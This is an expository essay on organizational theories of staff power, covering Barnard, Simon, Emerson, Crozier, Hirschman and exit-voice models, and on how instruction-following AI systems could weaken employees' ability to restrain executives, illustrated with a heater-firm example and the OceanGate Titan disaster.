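# Why executives need their staff's cooperation, and what changes when AI does the work

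## What staff can withhold from an executive

An executive is a person with the formal right to direct a firm, such as a chief executive or a president. Executives rely on other people to carry out most of what they decide, and those people can refuse, quit, work slowly or warn someone outside the firm. Staff power is the ability of employees to change what an executive does by withholding, or threatening to withhold, something the executive needs. Writers on management, sociology, politics and economics have studied it under various names for most of a century, nearly always assuming that the work needs people. That assumption has weakened because firms now give part of their work to instruction-following AI systems, which carry out the tasks their operator gives them and refuse only where their developer has trained them or set them up to do so. Whether an executive who relies on such systems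 escapes the limits that staff used to impose depends on what those limits were and how well they worked.

Suppose the chief executive of a firm that makes electric heaters orders it to ship a new model by the end of the month, and the engineers think the heater can catch fire. The order has no effect unless the head of engineering releases the design, a test manager signs the safety record, buyers order parts, assembly workers build the heater, salespeople persuade shops to stock it, and a clerk books the lorries. Each of these people makes a decision, though on most days nobody thinks of it as one. The test manager could decline to sign, or sign and then write to the regulator. The engineers could resign, or say that the final drawings need another six weeks. The chief executive can respond by overruling the engineers, sacking the test manager, or promoting a deputy who will sign.

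OceanGate, an American company, took paying passengers to deep wrecks in a submersible called Titan. The craft imploded in 2023, killing four passengers and Stockton Rush, the chief executive, who had designed it. US Coast Guard investigators found that Rush had ignored safety warnings and skirted regulations, and Michigan Public (2025) reported their view that he would probably have faced criminal charges had he lived. Staff had objected. In February 2018, according to CBS News, the company's former director of marine operations complained to the federal workplace safety regulator that OceanGate had dismissed him for raising concerns about the testing of the first hull. OceanGate responded by suing him for breach of confidentiality. The investigators concluded that the company used the firing of senior staff, and the fear of being next, to keep others quiet. Rush could do without the people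 who disagreed with him, and because he piloted the last dive himself, he did not need to find a pilot who thought the hull was sound.

### The right to command and the power to get something done

Newport's *Authority Revisited* describes the formal theory of authority and its main rival. In the formal theory, the right to give orders comes down from the top. Society upholds private property, property gives owners authority over their firm, and owners pass it to the managers they appoint. The heater order therefore has full authority before any engineer hears it. This is a fair description of who may give the order and who breaks a contract by refusing it, but it leaves open whether any heaters ship. Economists similarly distinguish formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over a decision. *Formal and Real Authority* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) argues that real authority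 may lie with a subordinate who knows more than the boss.

Chester Barnard, who had been president of the telephone company New Jersey Bell for eleven years, reversed the formal theory in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). He argued that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. She will accept it when she understands it, believes at the time that it is consistent with the organization's purpose, believes it is compatible with her personal interest as a whole, and is mentally and physically able to comply. The test manager at the heater firm understands what her chief executive wants and is able to sign. But she may think that selling a fire hazard contradicts the firm's purpose, and she may expect to take the blame. The order then lacks authority for her, even though the chief executive outranks her.

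Staff do not question every order, or no firm could function. Barnard's explanation is that each person has a "zone of indifference", a range within which "orders are acceptable without conscious questioning of their authority". Its width depends on how far the inducements of the job (pay, but also pride in the work and good company) exceed its burdens, so staff who are barely persuaded to stay will accept only a narrow range of orders. An executive can widen the zone by improving the inducements, but can also gain compliance by earning respect. Barnard distinguished the authority of a position from the authority of a person whose ability others respect, and he thought that a superior who had both could get people to accept orders far outside their zone. Staff are therefore least likely to stop the executive they most admire, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them as a safeguard.

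Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, built on Barnard's idea and renamed it the zone of acceptance. Under the stricter definition in his 1946 article *The Proverbs of Administration*, a subordinate accepts authority when he lets another person's decision guide his behaviour, whatever he thinks of its merits. An engineer who doubts that the heater is safe but ships it because the chief executive decided to is accepting authority, whereas one who ships it believing it is safe simply agrees with the decision.

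*A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) then made the zone a term of the employment contract. In a sales contract, the two sides agree in advance on exactly what will be provided and at what price, such as a certain number of heaters of a given design for a given sum. In an employment contract, they agree on a wage and a set of possible tasks, and the employer chooses among them later. This suits both sides when the employer cannot yet tell which task will be most useful and the worker does not much mind which one it turns out to be. The worker gives up the choice within the set but keeps the right to refuse anything outside it. Both sides accept the zone knowingly, and the paper derives the limits that rational parties would place on it.

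One objection is that bosses have the last word, and many people obey for fear of losing their jobs. One critic complained that Barnard's bottom-up view of power ignores how often leaders must control and repress. *The Concept of Authority*, a scholarly article on this dispute, answers that consent and coercion coexist, and that Simon's zone explains how, because staff reason from one set of premises at its edge and another inside it. Roughly, an employee at the edge asks whether to obey at all, and the threat of dismissal weighs heavily. Inside the zone, she takes the decision as given and gets on with the job.

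That seems right, but it exposes a weakness in Barnard's theory. His third condition, compatibility with personal interest, is so broad that a frightened employee who signs the safety record has "accepted" the order just as an enthusiastic one has. Any order that people obey meets the condition. The theory therefore establishes that staff hold a veto, but not what they lose by using it or what the executive loses when they do.

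Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník (2006), in *Disobedience and Authority*, put prices on both. In their model a manager needs a worker for a job that lasts two periods and cannot do it herself. The worker prefers one of two ways of doing it. With probability α his favourite happens to suit the firm, and each period done the right way brings in *H*. The manager can pay a cost *c* to find out which way is right and order it. If he disobeys, she can replace him before the second period at a cost *s*, and the newcomer's preferences suit the firm with probability β. Leaving out the discount for late payment, the three outcomes are worth:

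- letting the worker decide: 2α*H*
- an order that he obeys: *H* + α*H* − *c* (in the final period the threat of dismissal is spent, so he does as he likes)
- an order that he defies, after which she replaces him if his way was wrong: 2α*H* − *c* + (1 − α)(β*H* − *s*)

Suppose *H* is 100, both probabilities are one half and finding out costs 10. Leaving the worker alone yields 100 and an order he obeys yields 140, so the manager would like to give one. If he is going to defy her, the result depends on *s*, the cost of replacing him. When *s* is 20, the order still yields 105 and is worth giving. When *s* is 40, it yields 95 and she does better to let him choose, even though her formal right to give the order is the same.

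Marino and colleagues also looked for this pattern in a national survey of American organizations from 1996–97 and 2002. Workers had more autonomy where they were costly to replace and where they had good jobs available elsewhere. This correlation fits the model, but people who are hard to replace often know more about the work, which is the older explanation for why organizations leave decisions to them.

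### Labour, effort, information and assent

What an executive needs from staff comes down to four things, and they behave differently enough to keep apart.

Staff can withhold their labour by not turning up for work. Assembly workers at the heater firm might walk out, or engineers might resign together. Everyone, including the executive, can see when this happens.

Staff can turn up for work and still withhold effort. Marino and colleagues describe a sales manager who tells her team to push one product over another. The salespeople can undermine her by giving a lacklustre pitch for the one they dislike. None of them has refused her instruction, and she may never know why sales were poor. Simon thought economics most needed help in explaining effort. In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), he complained that economists who explained firms by self-interest and hidden information had left out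 authority, coordination and identification. By identification he meant that employees come to take the organization's aims as their own. People who identify with a firm do more than the minimum, so the firm loses that extra effort when they stop.

Staff can withhold information from their superiors or disclose it to outsiders. A technician who knows that a batch of heaters failed its test can keep quiet, so the chief executive makes decisions without knowing about the failure. The technician can also go to the regulator, as OceanGate's former director did, and deny his employer the silence it was counting on.

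Assent is treating an order as legitimate. Suppose the test manager asks for the instruction in writing and tells her colleagues that the chief executive has no business giving it. She may still sign. Withholding assent stops nothing by itself, but it moves the order out of what Barnard called the zone of indifference, where people comply without thinking, and every later step then needs supervision, persuasion or threats. Barnard seems to have later thought he had underrated this. Dubnick and Justice (2014) report in *Barnard's Regret* that, nearly two decades after his book, he believed moral responsibility might guide people in organizations more powerfully than executive authority. They suggest replacing indifference with ethical acceptance, so that the employee asks whether she can answer for what she is told to do.

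How much any of this constrains an executive depends on whether he can get the same thing elsewhere, how fast, and at what cost. The sociologist Richard Emerson likewise defined one party's power over another as the extent to which the other depends on it. The heater firm could replace its loaders by Monday with some overtime pay, so a loader who objects alone has very little power, but the firm might need a year to find another engineer who understands the heating element. A compliant deputy can sign a safety record in a minute, but the knowledge the signature should be based on may take months to rebuild. AI matters here because it could change all three factors at once, and by different amounts for each of the four things staff can withhold.

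Other people limit executives too. A board can dismiss a chief executive, shareholders can vote out the board, a court can stop a sale and a regulator can ban a product. They have the right to do these things whether or not the executive needs anything from them. In practice, these checks depend on information from staff, and they can fail even when staff provide it. Coast Guard investigators found that the workplace regulator never properly followed up the 2018 complaint about Titan, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*.

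Staff power is not good in itself. Employees who can block a dangerous product can also block a safety reform that makes their day longer, or shut out colleagues they dislike. In his own book, Barnard wrote that aversions based on race, nationality and class often seem pernicious, but then defended them as resting on "a sound feeling of organization necessities". An executive guided by what staff will accept may end up enforcing their prejudices. Theilmann (2022), in *The Functions of the Executive by Chester Irving Barnard*, calls this perspective overly functionalist, and Barnard's defense of these aversions shows the danger of explaining a workplace custom by its usefulness. But the power to object often protects the person it restrains. Rush, for example, ignored safety warnings and died in his own submersible.

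### What different kinds of evidence can show

Marino and colleagues' model predicts that if replacing staff becomes cheaper, managers will give more orders and tolerate less defiance. The model cannot predict how large the effect would be in any actual firm, and its result depends on its assumptions. One is that the manager can never do the job herself, which was only partly true of OceanGate's chief executive.

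Statistics on strikes, wages and output cover thousands of firms and can show how common something is, but they are worst at recording threats that worked. If the heater firm's chief executive drops the launch because he expects a walkout, there is no strike to count. A low number of strikes may therefore mean that staff are weak, or that executives give in before staff need to strike.

Historians can follow an industry for decades after machines took over part of its work, which no experimenter can do. But laws, prices and demand were changing in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the outcome the machines caused. Reports on single cases get closer to the mechanism, because an investigator with documents and witnesses can establish who warned whom and what the executive did next. But investigators are drawn to disasters and open revolts, while an engineer who quietly talks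 her boss out of an order leaves almost no record, so a collection of famous cases gives little evidence of how often staff prevail.

In an experiment, researchers can change one condition, hold the others constant and see whether people obey more or less. Participants risk some embarrassment and perhaps a small payment, much less than the salary an employee risks by disobeying. Researchers can give an AI system the same order hundreds of times at little expense, but the result applies only to that model with those instructions, and the next version may behave differently.

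Companies that build or use AI have records that no outsider could collect, especially on how much of their own work AI now does. But they choose what to measure and when to publish, and they have products to sell.

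## Power as dependence: theories from the sociology of organizations

The loader and the engineer at the heater firm differ in how hard they are to replace, and Emerson's theory of power builds on that kind of difference rather than on rank or personality. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) objected to treating power as something a person has. People often dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so he thought it empty to say that someone has power without saying over whom.

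### Emerson's theory

Emerson started from what people want from each other. One party, A, depends on another, B, when B can help or hinder A in getting something. A's dependence rises with how much A wants it and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere, counting the cost of doing so. (Economists measure something similar with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily a firm swaps one input for another when their relative price changes.) Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and then equated power with dependence:

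- A's power over B = B's dependence on A
- B's power over A = A's dependence on B

Both equations hold at once, so two parties can have a great deal of power over each other. Emerson called the difference between the two parties' power a power advantage. Power in this sense is a potential, which staff have even when they ask for nothing. An observer will see it only when they demand something the executive would rather refuse.

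Suppose that only four engineers at the heater firm can write the software that stops a heater from overheating, and that we score dependence from 0 to 5. The chief executive needs the software for every model he sells, and finding a new team would take a year, so his dependence on the engineers is 5. They like their salaries, but other firms would hire them next month, so their dependence on him is 2. The engineers have an advantage of 3, and if they insist on six more weeks of testing, they will probably get the extra time.

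Emerson thought such a relation unstable, because the stronger side tends to use its advantage and the weaker side then looks for a way out. Dependence has two ingredients and the relation has two sides, which gives four ways of restoring balance. Here the chief executive is the weaker party, and he can:

- want the engineers' work less, by dropping the models that need it
- find the work elsewhere, by training other engineers or buying software from a supplier
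- make the engineers want more of what he controls, such as titles, praise, or shares that they forfeit if they leave
- cut off their alternatives, for example by agreeing with rival firms not to hire each other's engineers, which competition law often forbids

Emerson expected the third case to rely heavily on prestige, because recipients value it highly and the giver loses little by granting it. If the chief executive raises the engineers' dependence on him from 2 to 5, their advantage disappears even though he needs them as much as before.

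Staff can make the same moves when they are the weaker side. Loaders can care less about the job, look for another one, make themselves more valuable, or form a union. An executive who can easily replace one loader may be unable to replace all of them, and Emerson regarded the union as the standard case of denying the stronger party its alternatives.

The weaker party can also change its own values so that obeying hurts less, which Emerson called cost reduction. A tester who fears for her job may persuade herself that the fire risk is small. She feels better, but the balance of power is unchanged, so she is just as exposed to the next demand. An executive with a large enough advantage may therefore meet less resistance over time, because staff no longer hold the objections they would have raised.

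Emerson explained authority as power that a group lends to the holder of a role. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the other professors support the demand. If the dean used threats to make the professor polish the dean's car, they would side with the professor. Barnard had focused on the person who receives the order. Emerson added the colleagues, who back some orders and resist others, so a test manager who refuses to sign a false record may have their support if they hear about the order and agree that it goes too far.

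### Secretaries, hospital attendants and mechanics

David Mechanic, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, asked in the same year why secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates can have more power than their position suggests. He answered that they control access to people, information, and equipment and other physical means of getting things done, which he called instrumentalities. At the heater firm, a secretary decides which callers reach the chief executive, a complaints clerk knows which model is scorching carpets, and a storeman has the only keys to the test rig. Mechanic thought such people gain more power the longer they stay, the more central their position, and the harder they are to replace. They also gain power where an organization has two lines of command, as hospitals do with doctors and administrators, because they can play one against the other.

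Mechanic drew one of his cases from the sociologist Thomas Scheff's study of a state mental hospital where attendants defeated a planned reform. Ward doctors stayed only a short time and had more administrative work than they wanted. The attendants took over some of it in return for a say in decisions about patients. If a doctor broke the bargain, the attendants withheld information, disobeyed him, and stopped protecting him from the many patients who wanted his attention. None of this required a rare skill. The doctors could have learned how the ward ran, but they did not want to spend the time, and in Emerson's theory that made them more dependent on the attendants.

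The French sociologist Michel Crozier found a purer case in the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly, described in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). Rules determined nearly everything in these plants, including who got which job, but not when a machine would break down or how long the repair would take. Only the maintenance workers could fix the machines, so production workers and supervisors had to stay on good terms with them. To protect this position, the maintenance workers passed on their knowledge by word of mouth and treated any operator who tinkered with her own machine as an offender. Repair documents also tended to disappear from the workshops.

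Crozier's case shows that staff can create scarcity as well as benefit from it. People can write down and teach machine repair, but the maintenance workers' power depended on nobody doing so. The case also shows that machines can increase some workers' power. Machines already made the cigarettes, and the workers who could repair them gained influence.

### Which departments have power, and how researchers tested the answer

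Crozier's idea reached a wider field through a textbook footnote. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989), David Hickson recalled learning from it that Crozier was about to publish a book suggesting that power goes to those who control areas of uncertainty. Hickson proposed to the University of Alberta that a team develop and test this idea. The resulting theory was about departments rather than individuals. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) argued that a department's power comes from a combination of three things.

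A department copes with uncertainty when it deals with unpredictable events so that others can get on with their work. KnowledgeBrief's *Strategic Contingency* quotes the example of an engineering department that quickly repairs breakdowns affecting several production lines. Centrality is how much other departments depend on the department's work. Non-substitutability is how hard it would be for the organization to get the same service elsewhere. A department needs all three to be very powerful. The heater firm's payroll clerks are central, since everyone would soon stop work if wages stopped, but an outside bureau could do the job. Its software engineers are hard to replace and cope with a dangerous uncertainty, but they would matter much less if only one minor model used their code.

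The team chose small breweries, and then packaging factories, because every plant had the same easily understood departments. Hinings, Hickson and colleagues published the results in 1974. They had used interviews and questionnaires to compare 28 production, marketing, engineering and accounting departments in seven plants. Coping with uncertainty was the best single predictor of a department's power, and the other conditions added to it. Hickson considered the results clear, although he thought the theory had become popular because it put the intuitively obvious into a usable form. The sample is small, and departments in the same plant are not independent of each other, so the test is better evidence for the general pattern than for the ranking of causes.

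Later tests had mixed results. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, surveyed and interviewed 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, found that a department's power came from its place in the flow of work through the whole organization, not from the balance of dependence between pairs of departments. If they are right, scoring the chief executive against the software engineers, as above, is too simple, because the engineers' power would also depend on how many other departments have to stop work when the engineers do.

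Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argued that the theory was still open to an older complaint about such models, that they neglect how power actually works inside organizations. One form of this problem that matters for executives is that the theory takes the division of labour as given, though an executive usually has the right to redesign it. He can make the software engineers less central by splitting their work among three departments, or the test manager less central by routing approvals around him, without hiring anyone new.

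### Outside money and a university's budget

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied the same reasoning to relations between organizations. They argued that no organization is autonomous, because each relies on others for what it needs to survive. As Wry (2013) summarizes their central claim in *More than a Metaphor*, outside organizations have power over a firm, and may constrain it, if they control resources vital to its operation. Their power depends on how important the resource is, how few others control it, and how much discretion they have over who gets it, according to AcaWiki's summary of the book. Firms respond by merging with the other party, forming joint ventures, or bringing its people into their own decision-making.

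The theory also predicts that staff who can get something the organization needs from outside will gain influence. Pfeffer and Salancik had looked for this in 1974 in 13 years of budgets for 29 departments at the University of Illinois. They asked each department head to rate every department's power, including his own, on an eight-point scale, and they counted each department's seats on university committees. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between rated power and seats on all committees. Powerful departments received a larger share of the general budget, even after allowing for their workload, national rank and number of faculty. Teaching load also affected the budget.

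In a companion paper, the two researchers asked where departments' power came from. A department's share of outside grant money had a correlation of 0.72 with its rated power, compared with only 0.14 for the amount of undergraduate teaching it did. Power seemed to matter most when resources were scarce. Department heads ranked graduate fellowships as the scarcest and most critical of seven resources, and a department's share of them had a correlation of 0.90 with its representation on the university research board.

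That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the research board made some of the allocation decisions itself. Counting seats on it as "power" and then finding that power goes with money comes close to measuring the same thing twice. The department heads' ratings are a more independent measure. Their correlation with graduate fellowships was 0.58, but it fell to 0.26 once the researchers controlled for objective criteria and national ranking. With only 29 departments, a correlation of 0.26 could easily be chance. The ratings may also be biased, since a department head asked which departments are powerful may think of the ones that did well in the last budget.

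Hills and Mahoney repeated the exercise with 30 budget units at the University of Minnesota, and their 1978 paper shows that the results depend heavily on how power is measured. When money was plentiful, the previous budget and workload best predicted how much discretionary money a unit gained. In the lean years of 1971 to 1974, having an external advisory board was the strongest positive predictor, which fits the idea that power matters more when money is scarce. But the number of committee seats, which had mattered at Illinois, did not correlate significantly with these budget gains in either period.

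Dulz, in *Characteristics of Perceived Environmental Uncertainty, Task Interdependence and Their Relationship to Subunit*, collected similar data from the sales, manufacturing and engineering departments of 12 firms, and measured both power and its supposed causes by people's perceptions. If respondents share the belief that important departments are powerful, such a study will find a relationship between power and its supposed causes whether or not those departments get their way.

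Emerson's theory has a similar circularity. He made power equal to dependence, so inferring dependence from who wins an argument will always confirm his theory. A test has to measure dependence separately, for example by how long it would take to find a replacement. Emerson accepted that no single measure would suit every setting, and left it to researchers to discover how desire and availability combine. The university studies measure some resources separately, such as grants, but they are about who gets a larger budget. A department can win a larger budget without being able to stop the president from doing something it thinks wrong.

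### Needing each other and needing the other more

Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski argued in 2005 that resource dependence theory had conflated power imbalance, the difference between two sides' dependence on each other, with mutual dependence, the sum. The chief executive and the software engineers, at 5 and 2, have an imbalance of 3 and a mutual dependence of 7. Two strangers at 0 and 0 are balanced, and so are two business partners at 5 and 5, but only the partners have strong reasons to accommodate each other. Emerson had noticed this too. He called the average of the two dependences the cohesion of a relationship, and insisted that balance does not cancel the power each side has over the other.

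Casciaro and Piskorski tested the distinction between mutual dependence and power imbalance on mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, while power imbalance made them less likely. They argued that the stronger firm profits from the imbalance and so has little reason to give it up. The same logic plausibly applies to disputes between staff and executives, though these are very different from mergers. If both sides would lose heavily from a breakdown, they have reason to bargain, but an executive who could easily do without the staff may see no need to listen to them.

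### When a machine supplies the scarce skill

Emerson described two children who are each other's only playmate. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them, who now has an alternative. Emerson predicted that this child would slowly come to dominate his old friend, though the friend has done nothing differently. A machine that can write the heater firm's control software is in the position of the new child. The chief executive's dependence on the engineers might fall from 5 to 2. If rival firms buy the same machine, the engineers also lose their outside offers, and their dependence on him might rise from 2 to 4. The engineers' advantage of 3 would then be replaced by an advantage of 2 for the chief executive. He would not need to install the machine to gain this advantage, provided that the engineers believed he could.

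The software would matter as much as before, since it would still prevent fires. But Emerson suspected that how much a group values a member depends more on scarcity than on importance. He asked whether a baseball team values its pitcher more than its centre fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find, and he leaned towards the second answer. On that view, the engineers would lose status as well as bargaining power, even if nobody thought their work less necessary.

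Technology has also increased workers' power. Perrow (1973), in *The short and glorious history of organizational theory*, recounts how more sophisticated technology took workers longer to learn, which made turnover expensive and so strengthened labour's position. The theory can account for both outcomes, because workers' power depends on whether the technology makes the skills the firm needs easier or harder to get. Instruction-following AI systems could do both in the same firm, by making ordinary programming skill easy to get while leaving only a few people who understand the unusual failures.

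If the firm owns the machine and can run it without help, the power that staff lose goes to the executive and the owners who appoint him. If the firm rents the machine, the executive depends on the supplier instead of his staff. By Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions, the supplier has most power when the firm cannot operate without the machine, few others sell anything comparable, and the supplier can decide whom to serve and on what terms. A firm that can switch suppliers in an afternoon is much less dependent, although switching takes longer once it has built its procedures around one system.

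Crozier's study of tobacco factories suggests that some of the power will go to whoever deals with breakdowns. With an AI system, that might be the few employees who notice when its output is wrong and know how to correct it. The theory predicts that they will be tempted to keep this knowledge out of the manuals, as the factories' maintenance workers did. The executive could insist on documentation or have the supplier handle failures remotely, but the second option would give the power to the supplier instead.

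The software engineers and the supplier may use their advantage for different purposes. The engineers could have used theirs to delay an unsafe heater, because they knew about the danger and would have been ashamed to ship it. A supplier with many customers may never hear of the heater, and would be more likely to use its position to raise the price. Salancik and Pfeffer, in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, saw internal politics as one of the few ways of keeping an organization in touch with its own reality. If the firm's safety work no longer gives anyone on the staff a strong bargaining position, the executive may get his way more easily but be less likely to learn that he is mistaken. Emerson's dean was also held back by professors who would side with their colleague, and an AI system has such colleagues only if people still work alongside it.

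## Leaving, protesting and staying: Hirschman's theory

Emerson's theory helps to estimate who needs whom, but not what an unhappy employee will do. The economist Albert Hirschman took up a version of that question in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), where he asked how the people in charge of a firm, organization or state find out that it is getting worse. Some members or customers leave, which he called exit. Others complain to the management, or to anyone who might put pressure on it, which he called voice. Either can alert managers to a decline while they still have time to reverse it.

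In The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, Justin Fox traces the idea to Nigeria's railways, which performed badly even though they had to compete with lorries. Hirschman thought this was because the customers most likely to complain, businesses with cargo to ship, had quickly switched to lorries. The railway's managers had a government subsidy, so they did not much mind losing the revenue, and they no longer had to deal with their best critics. Hirschman thought a public school could suffer in the same way if the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools.

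At the heater firm, the engineer who best understands the fire risk probably also has the best job offers. If she resigns, the firm loses the person who could have explained what was wrong. Hirschman still thought exit was useful. He believed an organization recovers best when some people react quickly, which warns it, and others react slowly, which gives it time and money to fix the problem. If every engineer resigned at once, the chief executive would know something was wrong but have nobody left to redesign the heater.

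Some managers would rather not hear complaints. Hirschman described a "lazy monopoly" whose managers are comfortable with its decline and happy for a rival to take the customers who would otherwise complain. He compared it with Latin American rulers who encouraged their opponents to go into exile. A chief executive can likewise encourage critics to leave by offering generous severance. He can also require their silence in return, as OpenAI did with exit agreements that put former employees' shares at risk.

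But the possibility of leaving also gives people who stay to argue more influence, because managers listen more closely to someone who might go. Hirschman therefore thought voice works best when people can leave but do not find it so easy that they skip the argument. He used "loyalty" to mean an attachment that delays leaving, and he thought it most useful when it holds back able people who would otherwise go first. A loyal engineer spends longer trying to change the chief executive's mind, and when she threatens to resign, he has reason to believe her.

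Loyalty can also make a critic ineffective. Hirschman discussed officials in President Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. They could tell themselves that the policy would be worse without them. Their colleagues treated them as the official doubters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. Similarly, an executive who asks the same engineer to give the opposing view at every meeting may appear open-minded but learn to ignore her.

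In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections* (first published in 1974), Hirschman (1980) decided that his case for voice had been too timid. He had treated protest as a chore, but the demonstrations after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University reminded him that people sometimes find it fulfilling, especially when they think the public interest is at stake. He predicted that customers would stop buying food that tasted worse but would protest about a health hazard. By that reasoning, the heater firm's engineers are more likely to leave quietly over pay and to speak up over fires. He also argued that voice carries much more information than exit. If engineers keep moving between equally careless heater firms, each firm may gain as many as it loses and not notice a problem.

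### When a protest works

Hirschman never wrote his theory as a formal model. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, did so for a citizen and a government, and the same arithmetic works for an employee and an executive. Suppose the heater firm's chief executive has cancelled six weeks of testing that a software engineer wants. Clark and colleagues give the thing in dispute a value of 1, which the executive has taken and the employee wants back. They measure three other quantities against it:

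- *E*, what the employee gets by leaving, when staying and putting up with the change is worth 0
- *L*, what the executive gains by keeping a cooperative employee
- *c*, what it costs the employee to protest

The engineer moves first. If she leaves, she gets *E* and he gets 1. If she stays and says nothing, she gets 0 and he gets 1 + *L*. If she protests, he can give way or ignore her. If he gives way, she gets 1 − *c* and he gets *L*. If he ignores her, she can still leave, which gives her *E* − *c* and him 1, or stay, which gives her −*c* and him 1 + *L*.

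We can solve the game by starting from the last move. Suppose *E* is 0.4, *c* is 0.2 and *L* is 3. An engineer whose protest has failed gets 0.2 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so she will leave. The chief executive can foresee this. Giving way is worth 3 to him and ignoring her is worth 1, so he restores the testing. That gives her 0.8, twice what she would get by resigning at once, so she protests.

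Without her other job offers, *E* falls to −0.5, and she will stay even if he ignores her, because leaving is worse. He therefore ignores her, since he can keep both the early launch and the engineer, which is worth 4 to him. She expects this and knows that protesting would leave her worse off, so she keeps quiet, even though he needs her just as much as before.

Suppose she has the offers again, but an AI system now does her work so well that the chief executive gains nothing by keeping her, so *L* is 0. She would still leave if he ignored her, but he would lose nothing. Giving way is worth 0 to him and ignoring her is worth 1, so her protest would fail, and she resigns without making one. A protest in this game succeeds only if the protester would otherwise leave and the other side would lose more from her leaving than it gains from getting its way.

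Clark and colleagues assume that *L* is always above 0, but the executive ignores the protest whenever *L* is 1 or less. An AI system therefore does not have to replace the engineer completely for her protest to fail, since lowering *L* to 0.9 is enough. The same employee can also win a small dispute and lose a big one, because the executive compares her value with what is at stake. If an early launch were worth 5 to him, an engineer worth 3 could not stop it.

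In an extended version of the model, the executive first decides whether to cancel the tests, and any protest does him some harm. With the original numbers he leaves the tests alone, because cancelling them would start a damaging row and he would then have to back down. In Clark and colleagues' model, the most powerful people therefore seldom protest, and neither do people with no way to leave, so a lack of protest, like a lack of strikes, proves little about how much power people have. East Germany looked stable until 1989, when Hungary opened its border with Austria and gave East Germans a way to leave. Many were soon protesting in the streets, and the government backed down, which showed that it had depended on them all along.

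The engineer knows her own job offers much better than she knows *L*. Clark and colleagues show that someone who wrongly believes the other side depends on her may protest without success. This mistake seems likely while a firm is bringing in AI, because staff may not know how well the new system works, and the chief executive may not either.

The game leaves out two ways in which a protest can work. The first is persuasion. Clark and colleagues' government does harm on purpose, whereas Hirschman was thinking of a decline that managers had not intended and would want to hear about. If the chief executive does not realize that the heater can catch fire, the engineer may change his mind by telling him, even if she has no other offer. The second is a threat to go to the regulator. In the game, a protest harms the executive equally whether or not he gives way, so that harm does not affect his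 reply. But he can avoid a report to the regulator by giving way, so the threat of one could move him even when *L* is 0, if someone who knows about the danger is willing to make the report.

### Unions and quitting

Clark and colleagues also assume that a group of protesters has already solved the problem of acting together, which is the hard part in most workplaces. A loader who complains about a freezing warehouse takes all the risk of annoying his boss, and if he succeeds, everyone gets the heating. Richard Freeman and James Medoff, two Harvard economists, used Hirschman's theory in *What Do Unions Do?* (1984) to argue that unions help workers act together. Economists had mostly seen a union as a monopoly that pushes up wages, but Freeman and Medoff thought it was also a collective voice. A union shares out the burden of complaining and protects the person who complains through a grievance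 procedure. It also speaks for older workers who are unlikely to leave, whereas a firm that attends only to resignations will mainly try to please younger workers who move easily.

If unions give workers an alternative to quitting, their members should quit less even when their pay is no better. Freeman's *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff in the Labor Market* (1980), which used surveys of individual workers, found that at the same wage, union members were less likely to quit and stayed longer in their jobs. They also tended to say they were less satisfied. Freeman and Medoff's explanation was that a union encourages people to voice complaints they would otherwise have kept to themselves or settled by leaving.

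Later researchers have generally confirmed that union members quit less but disagreed about why. Batt, Colvin and Keefe (2002), in *Employee Voice, Human Resource Practices, and Quit Rates*, found fewer resignations in unionized American telecommunications workplaces, after allowing for pay and many other personnel practices. Delery, Gupta and colleagues (2000), in *Unionization, Compensation, and Voice Effects on Quits and Retention*, found that in trucking the difference came mostly from better pay and benefits, with little sign that voice had a separate effect. Union members may also stay because they would lose their seniority by moving, in which case a low quit rate would partly reflect what they would lose by leaving. Freeman and Medoff's claim that unions often raise productivity has found less support. Barry Hirsch (2004), in *What Do Unions Do for Economic Performance?*, reviewed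 two decades of research and put the average effect close to zero.

These studies leave a gap in the evidence on what limits executives, because surveys record resignations well but rarely record whether a complaint changed a decision.

### What makes leaving costly

Hirschman later admitted that he had taken "too much for granted" that people could leave without losing anything. His main examples were customers, who can usually switch brands without much trouble. An employee who leaves may have to move house, give up her seniority and explain herself to a new boss, and her employer can make leaving even harder.

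A non-compete clause forbids a former employee from working for a rival, usually for a year or two. Starr, Prescott and Bishara surveyed about 11,500 American workers in 2014 and found that 18% had one at the time (*Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force*, 2021). The clauses were roughly as common in states whose courts would not enforce them. In a companion study, the same researchers found that workers with a non-compete were less likely to move to a competitor, whether or not their state would enforce it. Workers who haven't consulted a lawyer can be deterred by a clause that would fail in court.

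Changes in state law give better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can compare workers in that state with similar workers elsewhere:

- Michigan made non-competes enforceable in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older statute. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patent records to follow inventors and found that they changed employers about 8% less often than they otherwise would have. The drop was larger for inventors with narrow specialisms.
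- Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Locked In?*, found that mobility then rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%.

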